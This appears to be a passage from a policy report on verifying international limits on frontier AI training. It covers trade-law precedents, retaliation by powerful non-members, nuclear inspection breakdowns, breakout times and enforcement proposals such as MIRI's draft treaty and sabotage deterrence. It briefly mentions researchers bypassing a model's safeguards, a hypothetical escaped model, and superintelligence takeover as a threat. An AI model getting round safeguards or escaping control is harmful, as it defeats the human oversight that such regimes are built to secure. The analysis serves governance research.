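This would still depend on the developer's plans. A company may not decide to sell a model until after training it, and would then have no records to provide. If members excluded such a model permanently, they would give the company no reason to cooperate later. A sensible rule might admit the model after a more demanding examination and a delay, which would penalize the developer for the missing records without shutting the model out permanently. That penalty would not affect a developer that only uses its model internally, however valuable the model is to it.

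### Compatibility with world trade law

Excluding foreign products because of how their makers produced them may violate the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which generally forbid members to discriminate between trading partners. In the leading case, the United States had used a 1989 law to bar shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. To be certified, a country normally had to make its boats fit a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained that the United States was using its market to dictate their fishing laws.

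In October 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a country could in principle make imports depend on how foreigners caught the shrimp, under an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. Some of the turtles passed through American waters, which gave the United States a connection to the problem. But the judges found that the United States had applied its law unfairly. It had required every country to adopt essentially the American programme, without asking whether other methods would work. It had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but not seriously with the four complainants. It had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the Asian countries only four months. Countries that failed to qualify had no proper hearing or appeal.

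The United States kept the law but changed how it applied it. It offered to negotiate with the Asian countries, accepted other programmes that were comparably effective, and admitted shrimp from boats that used the device even if their country had no certificate. Malaysia challenged the new version and lost in 2001. The United States was required to make a serious effort to reach an agreement with Malaysia, but not to conclude one.

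An AI access rule modelled on that outcome would apply equally to members' own developers, give every country the same time to prepare, and offer both Washington and Beijing real negotiations before any exclusion. It would accept different inspection methods if they gave comparable assurance, and it would require reasons for decisions and allow appeals. The judges also objected that the United States turned away shrimp caught with the device because they came from uncertified countries. An AI certificate granted only to whole countries would have the same fault, since it would exclude a company that had passed every inspection if its country was uncertified. Members should therefore let individual companies qualify, which also makes commercial sense for the reasons given earlier.

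The comparison with shrimp is imperfect because online access to a model is probably a service, which would fall under a separate agreement. That agreement has nearly the same ban on arbitrary discrimination and has exceptions for public order and for protecting life and health, but none for natural resources. How much a member has to justify also depends on which services it has promised to open to foreign companies.

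Trager and colleagues think that restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably survive a legal challenge. Judges would consider how important the aim was, how much the restriction contributed to it, how severely it limited trade and whether a less restrictive measure would work. Few would dispute the importance of preventing a catastrophe. The restriction's contribution would be harder to prove if the developer kept training uninspected models for its own use. A complainant could also argue that testing the finished product would protect customers just as well. Members would need to explain what they learn from inspecting the training run that they could not learn from testing the model.

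They could also rely on the exception for essential security interests, which leaves much to each government's judgement. But in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could review whether a war or other emergency in international relations existed. A general fear of risky training runs might not qualify as such an emergency, although a recent attack by an escaped model would strengthen the case.

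Winning a WTO case might not end the dispute. The Appellate Body now has no members and has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. Unless both sides have agreed on another procedure, the loser can leave the case undecided by appealing. Members that excluded an American developer could therefore be acting legally and still face American tariffs.

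## When the non-member's government retaliates

A home state that objects to inspection can keep inspectors out and also punish the countries that insist on it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He did not explain how he would prevent it. But the United States, in one case jointly with China, has threatened other countries over their rules on airline emissions, ship fuel and company taxes, and each time those countries gave way at least in part.

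### Airlines in the EU carbon market

From January 2012, the EU required every airline that used its airports to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. The rule covered the whole flight, so an airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt needed allowances for its emissions over China and Russia too. Airlines received most allowances free and had to buy the rest. An airline that fell short owed €100 a tonne and could eventually lose the right to fly to Europe. American airlines challenged the law, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011 because it applied only to airlines that chose to use European airports.

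China's government barred Chinese airlines from taking part without its permission. In February 2012 more than twenty countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures. Chinese airlines expected the rule to cost them about 800 million yuan, or $125 million, in its first year. In March the parent company of Airbus said that China was holding up aircraft orders worth about $12 billion, nearly a hundred times as much. Airbus and several European airlines then asked their governments for a compromise. The US Congress passed a law that let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply.

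The airlines were more cooperative. By May 2012 all of them except eight Chinese and two Indian companies had reported their emissions for the previous year.

In November the European Commission (2012) proposed to "stop the clock" by not enforcing the rule on flights into and out of Europe. It said this would help talks on a global scheme at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Destination 2050, an alliance of European aviation companies, attributes the decision to foreign reactions. Both accounts are probably right, since the EU could avoid a trade war and cite the talks as a respectable reason for the suspension.

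The rule survived for flights within Europe. In 2016 ICAO adopted its own scheme, CORSIA, under which airlines pay for climate projects elsewhere. The German research institute SWP (2026) explains that they must do this only for emissions above 85 per cent of the 2019 level. An industry group cited by Euronews (2026) says that CORSIA covers about 60 per cent of the carbon dioxide from international flights.

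The EU has extended the exemption for intercontinental flights several times. In July 2026 the Commission found that CORSIA was still too weak, which obliged it under EU law to propose a wider rule of its own, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. It proposed to add only departing flights of up to about 5,000 kilometres, and only from 2029. This would extend the rule to more of the EU's neighbours, seventeen years after the EU first tried to apply it to everyone. Flights to New York and Beijing would stay exempt, as AeroXplorer's *EU ETS Aviation Could Expand in 2029* points out. ICAO (2026) objected even to this limited proposal on the day it was announced, and so did European airports, in ACI EUROPE's *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (2026). Several EU governments had already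 defended the existing exemption in a statement to the Council of the EU.

### The shipping framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can tighten its pollution treaty by a two-thirds vote. Its Net-Zero Framework would require ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes to use progressively cleaner fuel and pay into a fund when they missed their targets. These ships produce over 85 per cent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. The United States belongs to the IMO, so it could oppose the rule within the organization as well as threaten the rule's supporters.

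Days before the final vote in October 2025, three members of Trump's cabinet warned that governments supporting the framework could face port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews, commercial penalties and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning the session for a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49. In April, 80 per cent of those who voted for or against had supported the framework, but in October only 46 per cent opposed the delay. China changed sides, and Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained while other EU countries voted to continue.

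In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Members refused but reopened the text. By September at least two-thirds of them appeared to support central pricing of emissions, observers told The Maritime Executive in *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). That would have been enough to adopt an agreed text, but no vote took place. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that further talks in November ended without a text, and that several delegations now argued that the treaty did not allow mandatory payments. The IMO then gave the day reserved for the vote to its regular committee. On 4 December members deferred the decision for a second time, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves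 Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

The original framework is still technically under consideration. But Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that both the fuel targets and the pricing are open to negotiation again, and that observers expect the rules to start in 2029 instead of 2027. The EU's separate carbon charge on ships that call at its ports has continued since 2024, even though it covers half the emissions of voyages from other continents. Shipping companies want a global rule partly because they fear more such regional charges.

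### The global minimum tax

The minimum tax is the closest precedent for an AI regime because one of its rules let members act when other governments had not. In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed that multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year should pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that does not tax it. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, the group owes €15 million. That country can collect it, or else the group's home state can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the €15 million among themselves. France could therefore tax an American group because its profits had gone untaxed in a third country or in the United States itself.

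Congress never adopted the agreement. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States and ordered officials to prepare countermeasures. That May the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors and companies from countries that used the last of these rules. In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

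The wider group of 147 countries accepted the exemption in a January 2026 package. It applies to companies whose home country has a comparable system, with a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a domestic minimum tax and a tax on foreign profits. At first, only the United States qualified. It taxes its companies' foreign profits but lets them average profits from highly taxed and untaxed countries together, which the 15 per cent rule was meant to prevent. Each country can still charge American companies 15 per cent on profits they earn in its territory, and members will review the arrangement by 2029.

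### Tariffs, sanctions and pressure on allies

The United States has already made similar threats over technology rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that regulate American technology companies with tariffs and limits on chip exports. mfor.hu's *Ennyi volt a deal*, citing Reuters, reported that his administration was also considering sanctions on the officials responsible. A month later the EU fined Google, and Trump threatened to open a trade case, according to Kommersant's *Трамп пригрозил ответить на «несправедливое решение» ЕС оштрафовать Google*. In December the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped write the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country. US sanctions on the International Criminal Court's judges have been much harsher than this entry ban.

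The Supreme Court limited the president's power to impose tariffs quickly when it struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026. The administration is rebuilding them under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which, as Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains, requires an investigation and a hearing. The US Trade Representative opened the main investigations in March and announced proposed tariffs on 14 economies on 25 November, with hearings to follow in January. A tariff against a new AI rule could take most of a year, unless the administration used a case that was already open.

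The November proposals would allow such retaliation. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), the EU would face tariffs of up to 15 per cent, but 20 per cent if Washington found the EU's existing commitments or further talks unsatisfactory. The EU sells the United States goods worth roughly €500 billion a year, so an extra five percentage points would add about €25 billion a year in tariffs if nothing were exempt and trade did not fall. By comparison, the largest AI Act fine for the developer in the previous section's example was $1.5 billion.

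Retaliation also tends to fall on companies that have nothing to do with the dispute. The proposed American duties on Brazil cover aircraft and sugar, although one of the complaints behind them concerns digital trade, according to Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026). A European carmaker with little interest in AI inspections would have a strong reason to lobby against them if they threatened to bring a tariff on its cars, much as Airbus lobbied against the airline rule.

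Tariffs also raise prices for American importers, so they hurt the United States more than pressure through military alliances does. China has fewer allies to press, but it can withhold rare-earth exports and large purchases. The Standard's *Washington’s excess-capacity dragnet* (2026) contrasts Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU, which made concessions to limit earlier American tariffs, with China, which retaliated.

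### The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026

The United States can also withhold the AI models that members want to buy. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

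The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that older models could find the same software flaws. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that some observers suspected another motive, because the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

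On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore foreign users' access to Mythos.

Allies received no special treatment. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those that lost access, and the EU had to ask the White House to restore it, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

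The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and its rule on remote access to chips was five months away. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department soon removed the controls, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it could restore them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for future models. So the US government obtained commitments from a leading developer in less than three weeks by stopping it from selling two products.

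The order is evidence of what the US government can do, but much weaker evidence of what it would do to members of a verification body, because the order was not retaliation against anyone's regulations and Americans lost the models too. The damage to Europe was also small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that customers could still use older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open models that were only months behind. European public services did not yet rely on the leading American models.

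That protection would weaken if Washington restricted all American developers together. Washington had some influence over OpenAI as well, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. European governments and companies also depend far more on American cloud services than on any one AI model. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. Losing those services would stop ordinary office work, and members could not replace them in 18 days.

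A longer restriction would harm the United States too. AI Frontiers notes that the June order covered foreign staff whom American laboratories need to develop their models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order signaled to other countries that they should not build their future on American AI. Selective access would do the United States less harm. At the G7 summit, governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If Washington offered such access to countries that left a verification body, each member would have to worry that others would accept first.

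### Why some outsiders yielded

Market size alone does not explain why members backed down. In 2012 the EU's economy was about as large as the US economy and about twice the size of China's. The table compares the three disputes with cases in which outsiders accepted the rules.

| Dispute | What the outsider stood to lose | What members risked by insisting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, 1987–1992 | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Little | The main outsiders joined |
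| Chemical weapons treaty, 1997 | Up to $600 million a year in American exports | Little, because the US president wanted to join | The United States joined, with conditions |
| EU rule for airlines, 2012 | About $125 million in the first year for Chinese airlines | About $12 billion in Airbus orders, and other countermeasures | The EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights |
| Shipping framework, 2025–2026 | Higher fuel costs and lower oil sales | Port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials | Members postponed it twice |
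| Minimum tax, 2025–2026 | Extra tax on American groups | Up to 20 percentage points of extra tax in the United States | Members exempted American groups |

Members succeeded when they had little to lose by insisting on the rule and had something the outsider could not easily replace, such as the substitutes for CFCs. In the disputes they lost, the outsider's government could threaten a different industry with losses greater than the rule would impose on its own companies. Those industries then divided the members. Airbus and the airlines weakened support for the EU's rule, and shipping interests probably helped keep Greece and Cyprus from voting with their EU partners. The G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the minimum tax before the other countries had a say.

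The EU's General Data Protection Regulation shows that a powerful outsider does not always win. Since May 2018 it has applied to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Some American newspapers blocked European readers, but the large technology companies stayed and changed their products. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide.

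Even the American government adapted to European data-protection law. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because it gave Europeans too little protection from American intelligence agencies. American companies needed those transfers. In October 2022 President Biden ordered new limits on surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU approved transfers again in July 2023.

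The EU had some advantages in that dispute. Its law bound all member countries and applied to European companies as well as American ones. American companies could mostly comply by changing their products and paperwork. The US government had to change its surveillance rules but did not have to give up surveillance. The Biden administration also valued good relations with the EU more than its successor has.

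Accepting inspections of training runs would be a bigger concession for Washington, which wants to protect trade secrets and its lead over China. If members asked only for proof of a run's size, the dispute might resemble the one over data protection. If they limited how large a model American companies could train, the dispute would probably be closer to those over airlines and taxes, with much more at stake.

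### Designing rules to withstand retaliation

An equivalence clause lets a country meet the members' aim in its own way. The EU's airline rule already had one, which allowed the Commission to exempt arriving flights from countries with comparable measures. The clause did not prevent the dispute, because the objecting governments had no such measures and denied that the EU had any right to judge them. The tax package has the opposite weakness. Its conditions could hardly have excluded the United States, because the members wrote them after the G7 had agreed to exempt it.

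An AI regime should therefore define equivalence before negotiations with the outsider begin. Members could accept inspections by an American agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if the agency confirmed the size of each training run, reported to the verification body and let that body repeat a sample of the checks. The White House Accord would not qualify, because the results go only to a company's own board.

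Members could also introduce duties in phases. They might first ask developers that sell to public bodies to declare their training runs, then extend this to all sales, and finally require inspection. This would give developers time to adapt their records and their home state less to object to at each stage. But phasing gives opponents time to organise. The EU adopted its airline rule more than three years before it took effect, and the United States threatened supporters of the shipping framework before any ship had paid anything. The agreement should at least set a date for each decision and require more than a simple majority to postpone any of them.

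Pooled countermeasures would make it harder to punish members one at a time. The November tariff proposals set a separate rate for each economy and offer India, Singapore and Vietnam lower rates in return for agreements, which gives each government a reason to settle early. Members could promise to compensate any country the outsider singled out. If retaliation cost a member with 2 per cent of the group's combined output $3 billion a year, sharing the loss in proportion to output would reduce that member's part to $60 million.

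The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows joint retaliation. The Commission has up to four months to examine a threat, and a qualified majority of member governments then decides whether it amounts to coercion, so no single country can veto the finding. The EU can respond with tariffs or restrict the offending country's services, investment and access to public contracts. France's president called for its use in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had used the law, so the law's deterrent value remains uncertain. A four-month examination could also be too slow if the outsider has switched off a hospital's software.

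Members would therefore need substitutes before they adopted an access rule. They could keep open models running on their own machines for essential services and avoid relying on a single cloud provider. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe should also build data centres that American developers need. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power from a competitor, so the demand exists. Cutting Europe off would then do more harm to the home state's own companies.

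Rules aimed at companies can work even when a government objects, as when most airlines reported their emissions in 2012. A developer that wants foreign customers can also urge its own government to allow compliance, and politicians there are more likely to listen to it than to inspectors. But the home state can still forbid it to comply, and the June order took effect immediately. Members could reduce that risk by first asking for power readings, chip counts and hashes of training records. A government would find it harder to justify export controls on those than on a model's parameters or training code.

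## When a state expels inspectors or leaves the treaty

A verification body can also lose a developer that it used to inspect, because the home state expels the inspectors or leaves the treaty.

In the nuclear system, such cases usually begin when the IAEA's 35-government board finds a state in non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council. The Council then demands cooperation and may impose sanctions if the state refuses. The state can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty at any stage. Article X requires it to give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but nobody has to accept the explanation.

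### North Korea, 1992–2006

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites that American satellite images had linked to hidden waste. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March. The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. On 11 June, one day before the notice expired, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

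The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In the last ten days of December, North Korean technicians cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras, and the government ordered out the inspectors, who left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how states might leave an AI agreement, notes that disputes over the legitimacy of a withdrawal have caused tension before.

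The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until 14 October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. That was about 44 months after the report and more than 45 months after the inspectors left.

The inspectors left with useful knowledge. About 8,000 spent fuel rods had been stored in a pond at Yongbyon, with enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the IAEA knew from the broken seals when it had lost control of them. The pond was empty when the American scientist Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004. Governments could therefore estimate reasonably well how much plutonium North Korea had gained. They knew much less about uranium enrichment, which inspectors had never monitored. In November 2010, North Korea showed Hecker a modern enrichment plant whose size surprised him.

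### Iran, 2005–2026

Iran has reduced inspections in stages while staying in the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance in September 2005 for concealing nuclear work over many years and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The first UN sanctions followed that December. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and gave inspectors extra access in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators wanted to keep Iran's breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, at about a year.

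The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra inspections and withheld the recordings from the IAEA's cameras. It removed 27 cameras in June 2022 and barred several of the most experienced inspectors in September 2023. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but they knew less and less about related matters, such as how many centrifuges Iran was making.

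On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel attacked first, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, later told the Security Council that the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by late June for their safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. By November inspectors were back at several sites the attacks had not damaged, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*.

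This recovery did not last. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Pogled.info's *Техеран подготвя правен механизъм за излизане от ядрения договор* reports that in September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and when the Council met in October, they also opposed putting the matter on its agenda. Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) predicted that they would veto any new sanctions.

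In November 2026, the Bushehr power plant was the only facility inspectors had recently been able to visit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported that a deputy foreign minister said Iran would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met.

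The IAEA's last estimate, dated 13 June 2025, put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. By the Agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors do not know where the material is now, and still do not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is. As Libnanews points out, their inability to rule out diversion does not prove that Iran has diverted anything.

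Iranian lawmakers drafted a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March. Its supporters complain that membership did not protect Iran's nuclear sites from attack, as Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported. On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said parliament could pass such a law quickly once the leadership decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Members of an AI treaty would have the same complaint as the bill's supporters if someone bombed their inspected data centres.

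Both countries were much weaker than the states that wanted them inspected. The United States has left arms agreements with few consequences. In December 2001 it gave Russia six months' notice that it was leaving the treaty limiting missile defences, and nobody imposed sanctions. If the United States joined an AI agreement and later withdrew, it would probably expect similar treatment.

### How quickly an AI developer could break out

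A government that leaves an AI treaty may already have everything it needs for a forbidden training run. The table compares the nuclear intervals with the number of 10²⁶ FLOP runs that two sites could complete in the same time. The first site is the earlier example, where 29,000 H100 chips take 100 days per run. The second is Colossus 2, which could finish a run in about 2.6 days.

| Interval | Length | Runs on 29,000 H100s | Runs at Colossus 2 |
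|---|---|---|---|
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | 30 days | 0.3 | about 11 |
| Notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | 0.9 | about 35 |
| From the report on Iran to the first sanctions, 2006 | 322 days | 3 | about 120 |
| From the report on North Korea to sanctions, 2003–2006 | 1,340 days | 13 | more than 500 |

These figures give the shortest possible breakout time. Large runs often fail or need adjusting, and a developer that had obeyed a limit for years would have little recent practice with them. It would also need time to prepare data and refine the finished model. A few weeks may be more realistic than a few days for a site like Colossus 2. But a developer could do much of the preparation while still complying.

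Computing power may also become a poorer guide to breakout time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that breakout could be very short even with limited computing power if a state already has AI systems that can automate AI research. Members might then have to delete those systems, though the agenda says deletion looks difficult to verify.

Inspectors do not have to detect a training run before it finishes if the result gives no immediate advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading powers, in which an agreement holds only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Suppose a country needs a six-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival would take four months to notice the violation and restart its own programme. The country would then gain little by cheating. If a three-month lead were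 enough, the same response would come too late. The paper finds that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause.

The rival's obvious response is to resume its own development. Aarne and Petrie argue that this option makes AI agreements more stable than they look, because the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a violation. That may work between the United States and China, but it would not help Norway or Kenya, which have no leading developer that could resume work.

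### Preparing for a withdrawal

Members cannot prevent a sovereign state from leaving, but they can make sure they notice at once and can lengthen the time a breakout takes. The broken seals at Yongbyon gave the IAEA a clear date for the breach. In a data centre, cameras, power sensors and seals on the network equipment could send data continuously to the verification body, which would treat a lost signal as an alarm. Inspectors should also update their list of chips often, because every later estimate will start from the last inventory, and one that was already three months old when they left would be a poor starting point.

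Network limits could lengthen the breakout. If inspectors had allowed only slow connections between groups of 128 chips, as described earlier, the owner would have to rewire the building before it could train one large model. Nobody has measured how long the rewiring would take at a large site, but the inspectors would see it begin.

Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep running could in principle stop a breakout without anyone entering the country. But if each licence covered 10²⁶ FLOP, Colossus 2 would need a new one every two days. At 10²⁴ FLOP it would need one about every half hour, and a short communications failure could shut down services that hospitals rely on. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had secretly learned to bypass the locks would gain extra time, because its rivals would first have to remove the locks from their own chips. Scher and Thiergart expect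 most such technical methods to need years of research, so early agreements would depend mainly on people and cameras inside data centres.

Penalties can also start sooner if members agree on them in advance. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, once a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, just before it expired. The sanctions returned on schedule, although Russia and China refused to recognise them and Iran did not restore full access for inspectors.

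An AI agreement could use the same method on a shorter timetable. Chip deliveries might stop automatically if a site lost contact with the verification body for 24 hours and its owner did not admit an inspector. They would resume only after inspectors had checked the site or members had voted to continue them. The 24 hours would give an honest operator time to repair a broken cable.

The withdrawal clause needs more thought than negotiators usually give it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares notice periods with the time needed to build a data centre. The fastest build so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site would take 12. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Comparing notice with construction time suits a country that still has to build its data centre. If the country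 already has one, the notice period is useful mainly because inspectors may legally stay until it ends.

Members could therefore require a departing state to return or disable chips it bought as a member. Since 1978, American law has similarly required most nuclear supply agreements to let the United States demand its material back if the buyer ends inspections. The treaty could also confirm that a state remains responsible for earlier violations after it leaves, which is the normal rule in international law. But a state in a hurry may ignore exit terms, as North Korea did when it gave one day's notice, and members would then have to decide whether to use force.

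### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published the most detailed AI treaty that provides for the use of force. Scher and colleagues wrote it to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

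The draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approved methods and the written consent of on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Members would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research would make the limits obsolete.

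The draft would set a presumption against selling non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them. Sellers would need authorisation to supply non-members with other advanced chips. Members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models online. The draft encourages members to use their own intelligence services to monitor non-members.

If one member suspected another, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours of the order. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, could then order closer monitoring, the surrender of hardware or sanctions. States would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before resorting to "Protective Actions", whether or not the target was a member.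 Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

A state could leave after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and chipmaking equipment. It would remain a possible target afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea and suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Members could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

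These deadlines are very short by diplomatic standards but long compared with the time needed to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Our 29,000 chips could reach it in the 24 hours a state has to admit inspectors, and Colossus 2 could in about 40 minutes. The drafters considered destroying the world's AI chips, which might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that close monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

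The draft's treatment of evidence is harder to defend, because it assumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the computation the draft permits, so a non-member that trained a similar model just to get a better chatbot could become a target.

The draft would also be weakest against the United States and China, the two most powerful states. The executive council decides by consensus, so either country could block a challenge inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Each could still act alone on evidence it considered credible, so enforcement between them would depend on the threat of sabotage or attack.

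### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that such a threat already exists without a treaty. A state that saw a rival about to gain decisive power through AI would try to stop it, first by covertly sabotaging its training runs and, if necessary, by physically damaging its data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

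In the Cold War, each side deterred a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. MAIM instead depends on sabotaging a rival's work before the rival succeeds, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance which steps they would take and in what order, to build data centres away from cities and to let rivals see more of what happens inside those centres.

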